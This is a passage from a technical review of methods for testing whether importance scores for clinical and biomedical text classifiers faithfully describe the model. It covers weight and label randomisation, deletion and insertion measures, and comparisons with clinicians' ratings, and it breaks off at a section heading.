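A dictionary comparison can't show that the scores describe the model, even if it controls for word frequency. A program that highlighted every word in a medical dictionary would pass any such test without using the model at all. Researchers can catch this kind of failure by randomising the model's learned weights and computing the scores again.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

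Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests and tried them on image classifiers.

The weight test replaces the model's weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, researchers randomise the output layer first, then each layer below it in turn, until every layer is random. Alternatively, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others unchanged. At each step, they compare the new scores with the original ones for the same inputs.

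The label test shuffles the training labels, so each image gets a random label. Researchers train a new model of the same design on the shuffled labels and compare its importance scores with those of the original. Adebayo and colleagues trained the new model until it got more than 95% of its training labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

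The weights hold everything a network learns in training. If "pneumonia" gets the same score in a trained network and in one with random weights, the score must come from something the two networks share, such as the text, the network's design or the scoring method. Even if the score looks sensible, it cannot reflect what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation does not show how CT scans relate to their diagnosis labels if it stays the same when those labels are assigned at random.

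In their experiments, plain gradients changed substantially under both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed when they randomised the weights. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without a trained model.

### What MIND's own test covered

Bahadori and Price tested MIND by shuffling the weights of a CNN trained on the intensive-care measurements, not those of the model that produced their word lists. The CNN had eight layers and a final prediction layer. For each of the nine layers, they made five copies of the network with that layer's weights shuffled, then correlated each copy's MIND scores with the originals. They found the scores quite sensitive to the shuffling and concluded that MIND passes the test.

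They chose the CNN because they thought shuffling might destabilise LSTMs and transformers such as BioBERT. The worry is reasonable, since shuffling can make a network's outputs extreme or nearly constant, but later researchers still randomised BERT.

The CNN result is also hard to interpret because MIND's scores on that network had almost no correlation with any of the three averaged local methods. MIND may measure something different there, or its scores may be mostly noise, which would also pass the test. Learning the gates twice on the unshuffled CNN, from different random starts, would show how closely the scores agree when the model has not changed.

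Bahadori and Price did not run the label test, writing that it cannot be used because MIND describes a model's behaviour on an entire dataset. This does not rule out the test, which scrambles only the labels used in training and leaves the notes unchanged. MIND's objective contains no labels, so researchers could fine-tune BioBERT on shuffled lengths of stay, learn new gates on the original notes, and compare the new scores with the original ones.

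BioBERT's scores might well do worse than the CNN's on either test. Because the L1 penalty favours common tokens, a scrambled BioBERT would probably still give those tokens higher scores. If the scrambled model's scores followed frequency as closely as the real model's did for medical tokens (a correlation of 0.641) and were otherwise unrelated to the real model's scores, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.41 (0.641 × 0.641). Comparing scores within frequency bands would remove most of this correlation.

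### BERT and film reviews

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients and then randomised the network from the top down, with 10 random trials per layer. They compared the scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern and around 0 when they are unrelated. The median similarity was close to 0. The median rank correlation was also close to 0, though individual values varied widely. Training on shuffled labels also noticeably changed the highlighted words. The experiment was small, with averages over only ten examples.

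The same method behaved differently on an image classifier, where the outline of the object remained visible after randomisation. Integrated gradients multiply an averaged gradient by the distance between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score 0 and bright pixels tend to get large scores, so the picture remains visible in the scores even when the gradients are random.

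For text, each token has 768 such products, one per embedding dimension, and the analyst adds them up. Random gradients are as likely to be negative as positive, so the products largely cancel, and the scores retain almost no information about the original embeddings. Suppose embeddings have only four dimensions and each random gradient is either +1 or −1. If token A is 0.5 from the baseline in each dimension and token B is 0.25 from it, A's total can range from −2 to 2 and B's from −1 to 1, and each token is equally likely to score higher.

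Taking absolute values before adding removes this protection. A then always scores 2 and B always scores 1, whatever the signs of the gradients. Fan and colleagues combined the dimensions this way in their kidney tumour study, so their word scores might stay partly the same after scrambling. Real gradients also vary in size, but much of that variation averages out over 768 dimensions.

The same choice may explain why another study of text classifiers reached a gloomier conclusion. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested four BERT-type encoders on four tasks. For the gradient methods, they squared each dimension's contribution, added the squares and took the square root, which also removes the signs. They then took the top 25% of tokens from each of two models and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number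 on either. This table gives the averages as percentages:

| Method | Two models trained from different random starts | Trained model and copy with untrained output layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random lists would be about 14% similar. With integrated gradients, randomising the output layers changed the list only slightly more than retraining did. SHAP, which scores whole tokens and has no dimensions to combine, clearly separated the two cases. But the encoder below the output layers kept its trained weights, so some of the similarity may be genuine.

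### How the comparison can mislead

The result can depend on the similarity measure. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, re-examined Adebayo and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients barely changed on handwritten digits when the network was randomised. About 80% of the pixels in those images are black and score 0 in any network. Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values, which puts the zeros together at the bottom of both rankings and produces a rank correlation near 1. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at around 0.4, which is what multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers would produce.

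MIND scores are never negative, so this problem applies to them. Tokens that never occur in the notes get gates of about 0 in every model, so including them would make a scrambled model look similar to the real one.

Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75 because all the numbers are positive. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, the cosine between the old and new scores was still 0.963 after randomisation, but the overlap between the top 10% of image patches had fallen to 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. For MIND, rank correlation and top-k overlap among tokens that occur in the notes would be safer measures.

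The test's result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may respond to it too. If so, an accurate method should highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where this could not happen, for example by placing two photographs side by side and letting only one determine the label. In an image with an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained model but both photographs for the random one. Its earlier failure may therefore have been due more to the task than to the method.

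In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the cascading test. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so features that strongly activate the lower layers will probably still dominate the output. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and BERT has them throughout. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in an image classifier with skip connections, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so faithful scores should not have changed much either.

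Binder and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, pure noise gets the best possible result on a common measure of image similarity. A method that generated new random scores on every run would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the weight test only to check whether scores respond to randomisation, not to rank the methods that pass. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the test on image classifiers but leaves out the similarity measure because of their criticism.

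It also helps to know how much scores vary between equally good models. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a BERT-type model for each task, changing only the random seed, and measured how well each model's word scores correlated with the average of the others'. The correlation was almost perfect when the class depended on whether a sentence contained "John" or "James". When the second class was defined only by the absence of "John", the correlation fell to about 0.7 for sentences in that class, which had no decisive word. A correlation of 0.6 with a scrambled model would therefore be more alarming if retraining on the true labels gave 0.7 than if it gave 0.99.

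### The missing control for a dictionary check

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks need controls against the same kind of mistake. In one experiment, simple classifiers used BERT's internal representations to predict the sentiment of film reviews. They did better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers built on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT.

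*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for generative language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study extracted features from each network's internal activity, described them in words, and scored how well a language model could use the descriptions to pick out matching text. The scores were similar for trained and randomised networks.

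The gap between dictionary tokens and other tokens in the BioBERT study might also appear in a network that has learned nothing about length of stay. A control experiment could test this in four steps:

1. Compute the frequency-matched gap for the real model. Repeat with a few models fine-tuned on the true labels from other random seeds, to see how much the gap varies.
2. Shuffle the lengths of stay among patients, fine-tune BioBERT on them, learn new gates on the original notes, and compute the gap again. Repeat with new shuffles.
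3. Do the same for networks with random weights throughout, including the embeddings, and no training.
4. For each type of control, calculate a p-value with the same formula as for shuffled medical labels, counting controls instead of shuffles.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula and notes that it is valid for any number of controls. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

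The two controls are useful together because a model fine-tuned on shuffled labels still has BioBERT's pretraining on medical text, while a random network does not. These invented gaps show how to interpret the main outcomes:

| True labels | Shuffled labels | Random weights | Likely source of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | The notes, the word list or the scoring method |
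| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | Pretraining on medical text |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | The true lengths of stay |

The first outcome is possible even after matching on frequency. For example, medical words may appear several times in a few notes, while other words with the same total count are spread over many notes. Shrinking a word's embedding then affects the output differently for the two groups, even in a random network. Only the third outcome supports the claim that the model learned from the labels to rely on dictionary words. That outcome would not show that those words are fair evidence, since a planned rehab booking could produce the same gap.

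The gap can be larger with shuffled labels than with true ones even when the real model relies on medical words. Memorising random labels requires words that identify individual notes, and the names of unusual diseases and drugs can identify a note well.

The amount of training on shuffled labels therefore affects the result. After a short run, the model may predict the median stay for everyone, since that is the best constant prediction under the L1 loss. Nearly all its gates could then close, and the gap would vanish only because the model was ignoring its input. For a fair comparison, researchers should train the model until it fits the shuffled labels about as well as the real model fits the true ones, and report both errors.

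The stopping rule also needs adjusting, because its limit of 0.08 hours is 0.1% of the spread if a model's forecasts typically differ by 80 hours, but 8% if they differ by 1 hour. Rescaling each model's output to the same spread before learning the gates would make both the limit and the penalty comparable across models. This won't work for a model whose output is almost constant, so such a model should count as a failed control.

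Researchers could account for the newborns in the BioBERT data by shuffling lengths of stay separately among newborns and among adults. A model trained on these labels can still learn that the two groups have different stays, but the labels contain no other information about who stays longer. If dictionary words outscore other words by as much in this model as in the real one, their higher scores may reflect little more than the model's ability to tell a newborn from an adult.

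## Deleting words to test the scores

A randomisation test detects scores that don't depend on what the model has learned, but scores that are pure noise pass it. A deletion test can detect noise as well. Researchers remove the highest-scoring words from a note, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. If the scores describe the model, removing those words should change the prediction more than removing other words.

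### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion

The most common definitions come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let P(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class for note x, and let T be the set of top-scoring words. Then

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without T)  
sufficiency = P(x) − P(T alone).

Suppose a model gives a note a probability of 0.9. Deleting the two highest-scoring words lowers it to 0.4, and keeping only those two words lowers it to 0.8. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Good scores produce high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the words are sufficient.

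Using both measures helps when a note repeats a word, because leave-one-out scoring can miss that word's importance. If either of two mentions of "pneumonia" is enough for the prediction, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so that mention has a comprehensiveness of 0 and looks unimportant. But its sufficiency is also 0, which shows that the mention alone is enough.

An insertion test starts from a text with its words hidden and measures how much the prediction rises when the top words return:

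insertion effect = P(T alone) − P(empty text).

If the model gives an empty text a probability of 0.3, the insertion effect in the example is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

All these numbers depend on how many words count as top words. The usual solution is to repeat the deletion at several sizes and average the drops. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where the curve shows the prediction as more and more words disappear:

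AOPC = (d₀ + d₁ + … + d_K) / (K + 1).

Here d_k is the drop at step k, and d₀ is 0 because no tokens have been removed. *ERASER* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in five steps, or 4, 20, 40, 80 and 200 tokens in a 400-token note. If the drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the AOPC is 2.2/6 = 0.37. Some researchers leave out the zero step and get 2.2/5 = 0.44 from the same predictions, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

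For length of stay, a forecast in hours can replace the probability. MIND's training already includes something like a sufficiency test, because the forecasts must stay nearly the same after the embeddings are shrunk. That test does not measure how much the forecasts would change if only the high-scoring tokens were deleted.

Sarpong and Commey list another check, completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change from the baseline prediction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass it by construction, so passing is not evidence that they credit the right words.

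### Equal results from different words

Zhou and colleagues ran a two-sided deletion test on BioLinkBERT, the encoder that they had fine-tuned to judge whether published studies are methodologically rigorous. Removing a token with a negative score should raise the probability of "rigorous", so they removed positive and negative tokens separately:

AOPC = [Σ_i (P(x) − P(x without the top i positive tokens)) + Σ_j (P(x without the top j negative tokens) − P(x))] / (K_p + K_n).

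P is now always the probability of "rigorous", and K_p and K_n are the numbers of positive and negative tokens. The test used 200 study abstracts, spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities. Difficult cases were therefore common, and the classifier was right on only 70.5% of the 200 abstracts, compared with 87.9% of its full validation set.

Besides SHAP and integrated gradients, they tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model that much stronger models have since replaced. GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's new predictions, and then scored every token. In one version it received only the tokens' positions, and in the other it also received the tokens themselves.

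| Source of scores | AOPC, all tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

Zhou and colleagues report no result for random scores. With equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, random scores should average about 0, because the formula adds the typical effect of removing tokens once and subtracts it once. GPT-4o therefore did only slightly better than chance. It had enough data, with results from at least 100 more runs than there were tokens in the abstract, while SHAP needed only 86 runs for a 512-token text.

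The negative values in the last column mean that removing GPT-4o's "negative" tokens lowered the probability of rigour instead of raising it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's reasoning. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that masking almost any text lowers this classifier's output. An input containing only padding gets a probability of 11.7%. When the researchers reversed the signs of all GPT-4o's scores, removing either group still lowered the probability. Some of the drop for SHAP's and integrated gradients' positive tokens may have the same cause.

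SHAP and integrated gradients did about equally well, yet their scores correlated at only 0.367, or 0.275 by rank. Both can do well because a text often contains several words that support the same conclusion. If "randomized" and "blind" both suggest a rigorous study, removing either one first may lower the prediction about as fast. AOPC also depends only on how the scores rank the words, not on how large the scores are. A good AOPC therefore supports the ranking as a whole much more strongly than it supports the score of any one word.

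Integrated gradients and SHAP also agreed only partly in the 2026 dementia study by Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, who compared them on 20 tokens from the top and bottom of the integrated-gradients ranking. The rank correlation was 0.362, and the two methods gave the same sign to 11 tokens, when random signs would match on 10 on average. For example, "cookies" raised the predicted probability of dementia according to integrated gradients but lowered it according to SHAP. Some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers averaged integrated gradients over five trained models but ran SHAP on one.

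Retraining can also produce two equally accurate models that rely on different words in a correlated pair, such as "respiratory" and "distress". A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated.

### An accurate model with unfaithful scores

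Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's main result concerns three BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts. In the test transcripts, people describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene that clinicians commonly use to assess language. The first model fills in a blank at the end of the sentence "Patient has diagnosis" with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia", which determines its answer. The second is an ordinary classifier that receives only the transcript. The third is an ordinary classifier that also receives the extra sentence, to test whether the wording alone makes a difference.

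The researchers trained each model from five random seeds and tested it on 48 transcripts, half of them from people with dementia. They ranked words by how strongly integrated gradients counted them as evidence for dementia, then measured insertion effects for the top 5%, 20% and 50%:

| Model | Accuracy | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fills in the blank | 0.829 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
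| Transcript only | 0.808 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Transcript and sentence | 0.808 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

Restoring the words scored as evidence for dementia made the most accurate model less likely to predict dementia. The highest-scoring of these words included "reach", "out" and "cookies", and the words that counted most against dementia included "lid" and "curtains". Many of these words describe the picture, so even if they help to separate the two groups in this test, they would be of little use in a conversation about something else.

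The accuracy lead is only one transcript out of 48, and the transcript-only model ranked patients by risk better (AUC of 0.891 against 0.876). Deletion also separated the models less clearly than insertion did. Removing the top 5% lowered the probability by 0.008 in the most accurate model and by 0.026 and 0.030 in the others, but the standard deviations across seeds were at least about as large as these effects.

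The paper's definition of insertion is unclear too. It describes restoring the selected words to a text in which they are masked, which would give the same number as deletion. The published numbers differ, so the researchers must have masked other words in the starting texts as well. If they used BERT's standard mask token, the masked words would look just like the blank that the first model has to fill. That could disrupt this model's predictions more than those of the other two, even if its importance scores were accurate.

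### How far down the list the words matter

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers should take every word seriously in a published list of ten important words. They fine-tuned a ModernBERT encoder on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. For 20 test notes, they computed LIME scores and removed the top ten tokens one at a time.

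Removing the first one or two tokens usually lowered the model's confidence sharply. After the first three or four, further removals changed little. Removing random tokens caused a more gradual decline, so LIME had found some words that mattered. Miok and colleagues conclude that the rest of the list contributes little to the prediction.

The curve could also flatten because the removals are cumulative. The model's prediction may already have changed by the time the fifth token is removed, so removing that token could have little further effect even if it mattered in the intact note. Removing each of the ten tokens separately from the intact note would distinguish these explanations.

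Among the 200 tokens in the 20 lists, the most frequent included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. After filtering, the list included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", which look much more like reasons a doctor would give. Miok and colleagues present the non-medical tokens as a weakness of LIME, but the deletion test did not examine function words separately. "No" may have been among the few tokens that drove a prediction. Deleting only the function words, and then only the medical words, would show which group the model depends on more.

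### A note with holes in it

The main objection to all of these tests is that a note with missing words is unlike anything in the model's training data. When the prediction changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or the strangeness of the input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, every importance score depends on the model's output for that token. Fine-tuning never trained the model to classify the mask token, so the scores partly reflect arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

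To test their length-of-stay model on incomplete text, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, then used LIME to create 500 versions with random words deleted. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One version scored 0.778 even though it was missing "hypertension", "kidney", "chest" and "troponin".

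The 17.2% figure describes only broken variants of one invented note. The model was trained only on kidney-stone patients, so even the intact note was unlike its training data. Miok and colleagues don't report the intact note's probability. If it was 0.95, a drop to 0.778 would be reasonable for a fragment that still mentions diabetes and nitroglycerin.

The measures are also easy to manipulate because texts with deleted words are unusual inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to change a model's answers only when words have been removed from the text. On articles about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based scores from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness of random scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65, so an uninformative ranking can also get a high value.

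The result also depends on what replaces the deleted word. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show that this choice can determine which scoring method performs best, even for a linear model. For example, if F = 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, setting a to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting b to zero changes it by 1. This test favours gradient times input and integrated gradients, which rank b first. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 when added to a and 0.5 when added to b, so this test favours plain gradients, which rank a first.

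In one set of experiments on images, most of the score in insertion tests came from highly unnatural inputs, while most of the score in deletion tests came before the images became very strange. If the same holds for text, the dementia study's reliance on insertion is a weakness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only when the words are removed in the same way.

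A closed gate in MIND produces an embedding of zeros, so a deletion test that uses zeros as filler would favour MIND over other methods. Zeros may also disturb the model more than necessary. When Hase and colleagues removed random tokens, zero embeddings reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10 percentage points more than mask tokens did. A deletion test of MIND's scores should therefore also use mask tokens.

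### Making the test fairer

One remedy is to replace the missing words with plausible ones from a language model. This keeps the text readable, but *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) notes that BERT restores a masked word correctly about half the time, so predictable words score too low. In "shortness of breath", BERT would probably restore "breath", and the clinical model's prediction would hardly change however much it relies on that word. The study instead uses a generative model to fill the gaps with whole phrases. A replacement can also introduce new evidence, for example by turning "fever" into "seizure".

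Removing less text is simpler. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde treat their 50% condition only as a stress test, since a transcript with half its words hidden is clearly unnatural. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which hide part of each embedding instead of whole words. For comprehensiveness, a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of the numbers in its embedding, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%.

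This creates a new problem, because methods that give higher scores remove more information. If two methods rank the words identically but one gives an average score of 0.6 and the other 0.2, the first hides three times as much of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the amount of information each method is expected to remove.

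A random-deletion control is easy to run and works with any filler. The analyst removes the same number of random words, repeats this many times, and subtracts the average drop in the prediction from the drop caused by removing the top-scored words. If removing the top five words lowers the prediction by 0.30 and removing five random words lowers it by an average of 0.12, the top words account for an extra 0.18. On film reviews in *ERASER*, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores, so nearly a third of LIME's result could have come from removing text of any kind.

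Of the three clinical and biomedical studies above, only the one by Miok and colleagues included this control. The control is imperfect because random deletions mostly hit ordinary words, and deleting a diagnosis may disrupt the text more than deleting "the". A stricter control would delete random words similar in frequency and type to the high-scoring ones, such as other medical nouns.

Retraining addresses the objection most directly. Hase and colleagues trained BERT on both complete texts and copies with most of their tokens removed, so that gaps would no longer be unusual in its input. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but the faithfulness measures changed considerably. On the articles about clinical trials, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.48 to 0.34. Part of the original score probably arose because the model had not been trained on texts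 with gaps. The retrained model may also have learned to rely on more words, because most were missing from many of its training texts. In either case, the new scores describe the retrained model, so a hospital can't use them to check the model it already has.

Another kind of retraining, called ROAR, removes the top words from all the training documents, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. This tests whether the removed words contain information that the remaining words lack. If the original model relied entirely on "ventilator" but "intubated" appears in the same notes, the new model can learn to use "intubated" instead and be just as accurate. "Ventilator" would then seem unimportant, even though the original model depended on it.

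### When fewer words give a stronger prediction

Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with only the top words than with the whole text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) found this in emergency triage, testing models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. The inputs were artificial patient descriptions that combined warning signs, such as very low blood pressure, with neutral history. Some also contained an alarming but irrelevant sentence, for example about a worried family.

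The table gives average sufficiency for the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, when it judged whether a patient needed immediate care:

| Source of scores | Other words deleted | Other words replaced by a placeholder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | −0.096 | −0.009 |
| SHAP | −0.108 | 0.004 |
| SHAP on log-odds | −0.124 | −0.028 |
| Random | 0.366 | 0.337 |

Keeping only the top words by the last kind of SHAP score raised the probability of the model's answer by about 12 percentage points. Delaunay concludes that neutral and distracting sentences make the model less certain. This may be true, but the effect almost disappears when a placeholder marks each missing word. Deletion leaves a short, dense list of warning signs, and its length or density may itself increase the model's confidence. The placeholder is not neutral either, because it does not appear in the pretraining of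 models of this type. The model was also right on only 63% of these questions, so the result may not apply to more accurate models.

Hase and colleagues had found a similar effect in BERT. On the clinical-trial articles, their best search method found sets of words that raised the model's confidence by an average of 21 percentage points. Lower sufficiency is usually treated as better, so such sets score better than one that reproduces the original prediction exactly. In the worked example, two words that give 0.97 by themselves would have a sufficiency of −0.07 and would rank above two words that give 0.90. A value close to 0 seems better than a very negative one for describing how the model reached 0.90.

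### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

Even scores that do well in deletion tests may not show how a prediction would respond to a particular change in the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

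A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the input is a laboratory value on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 1. Three models give these outputs, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Output if the value rises slightly above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
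| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls |

The lines continue in the same direction beyond 1. Because there is only one input, completeness means its score equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0. All three models therefore get a score of 1, although each responds differently to a small increase in the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any input, any local behaviour and any score. If the family of possible models is flexible enough, it includes a model that behaves in the chosen way near the patient's value and still gets the chosen score. Someone who sees only the score then cannot reliably tell a rising output from a falling one. In statistical terms, every test based on the score satisfies

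specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of reporting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model lacks it. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, so scores may still be useful for a particular trained model. They are correct if the model is known to be linear, for example. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

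None of these experiments used text, and the theorem only partly applies to text. It assumes that inputs can vary continuously and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered. Deleting a word moves its embedding to the baseline, so the theorem does not cover deletion, although the "no pneumonia" example shows that the scores can mislead there too. Replacing "severe" with "moderate" fits the theorem better, because it moves the embedding to a point other than the baseline. A reader therefore cannot infer from a score of +2 days for "severe" what the model would forecast with "moderate".

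Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs. This can take many runs when the inputs are numerical. The researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to small changes in a group of ten inputs. Words usually have fewer relevant alternatives. To find out how a length-of-stay model responds to "severe", an analyst can replace it with "mild" and then "moderate" in every note that contains it. This takes two extra runs per note and doesn't require importance scores.

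## Comparing the scores with clinicians' judgement

To judge whether a forecast should depend on a particular word, researchers ask clinicians, or other people who work with medical records, which words matter, and compare their answers with the importance scores. A medical dictionary isn't enough to judge this, and replacing "severe" with "mild" only shows whether the forecast depends on the word.

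### Three ways of asking

The quickest way to get clinicians' judgement is to have them rate words without showing them a note. They can say that "dementia" matters more for readmission than "aspirin", while a dictionary only lists both words. But they have to imagine the context, and "fall" might mean an accident at home or a fall in blood pressure.

Clinicians can also rate how well each word supports a particular class. The medical word "hippocampus" strongly supports scanning a patient's brain for the cause of seizures, but only weakly supports scanning for a stroke. Comparing these ratings with the importance scores can show that a model connects a medical word with the wrong class.

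The most laborious way to compare the scores with clinicians' judgement is to have experts mark the evidence in each note. An expert who reads "no pneumonia" will not mark it as evidence of pneumonia. The marks also show evidence that the model overlooked, whereas a dictionary lookup checks only the words that scored high.

### Swapping words and asking three clinicians

*Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used general ratings to compare two models that predict readmission within 30 days from MIMIC-III discharge notes. One was a fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, and the other was a set of boosted trees, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The boosted trees received a weighted count of each word, with no information about word order. The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.700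 for BioClinicalBERT and 0.715 for the boosted trees.

To score a word u, the researchers replaced it with other words and measured how far the prediction moved:

score(u) = (1 / 15L) × Σ_j Σ_i | f(x_j) − f(x_j with the first u replaced by h_i) |

Here f is the predicted probability of readmission, x_1 to x_L are the notes that contain u, and h_1 to h_15 are the replacements. Five replacements are random entries from BioClinicalBERT's vocabulary, five are the most frequent tokens in the notes that contain u, and five are the words that BioClinicalBERT, before fine-tuning, predicts as most likely in that position. If a note's predicted risk falls from 0.30 to 0.22 when "flu" replaces "stroke", that swap contributes 0.08 to the score. A rise of 0.08 would contribute the same amount, so the score measures the size of the change but not its direction.

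At first Cao and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the word, but common words then tended to rank higher in both models, with correlations of about 0.6 between frequency and rank. Replacing only the first occurrence largely removed this pattern, but it also brings back a problem of leave-one-out scoring, since a note that mentions dementia five times still mentions it four times after the swap.

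Three clinicians then rated 49 words from 1 to 5 for their significance in predicting readmission, and the researchers combined the ratings into one ranking. Its rank correlation with the word-swap scores was 0.575 for BioClinicalBERT and 0.126 for the boosted trees. These are some of the ranks, where 1 is the most important and tied words share a rank:

| Word | Clinicians | BioClinicalBERT | Boosted trees |
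| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| overdose | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dementia | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| pancreatic | 6 | 4 | 35 |
| anticoagulation | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| diabetes | 13 | 39 | 24 |
| expired | 16 | 21 | 1 |
| allergies | 32 | 12 | 46 |
| increase | 32 | 48 | 4 |

Cao and colleagues suspected that the boosted trees relied on spurious words, which might not be predictive at other hospitals. They tested both models, without further training, on 45,120 records from another hospital system, NYU Langone Health. BioClinicalBERT's AUC fell by 0.067 to 0.633, and the boosted trees' AUC fell by 0.11 to 0.605.

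### What 49 words and two models can support

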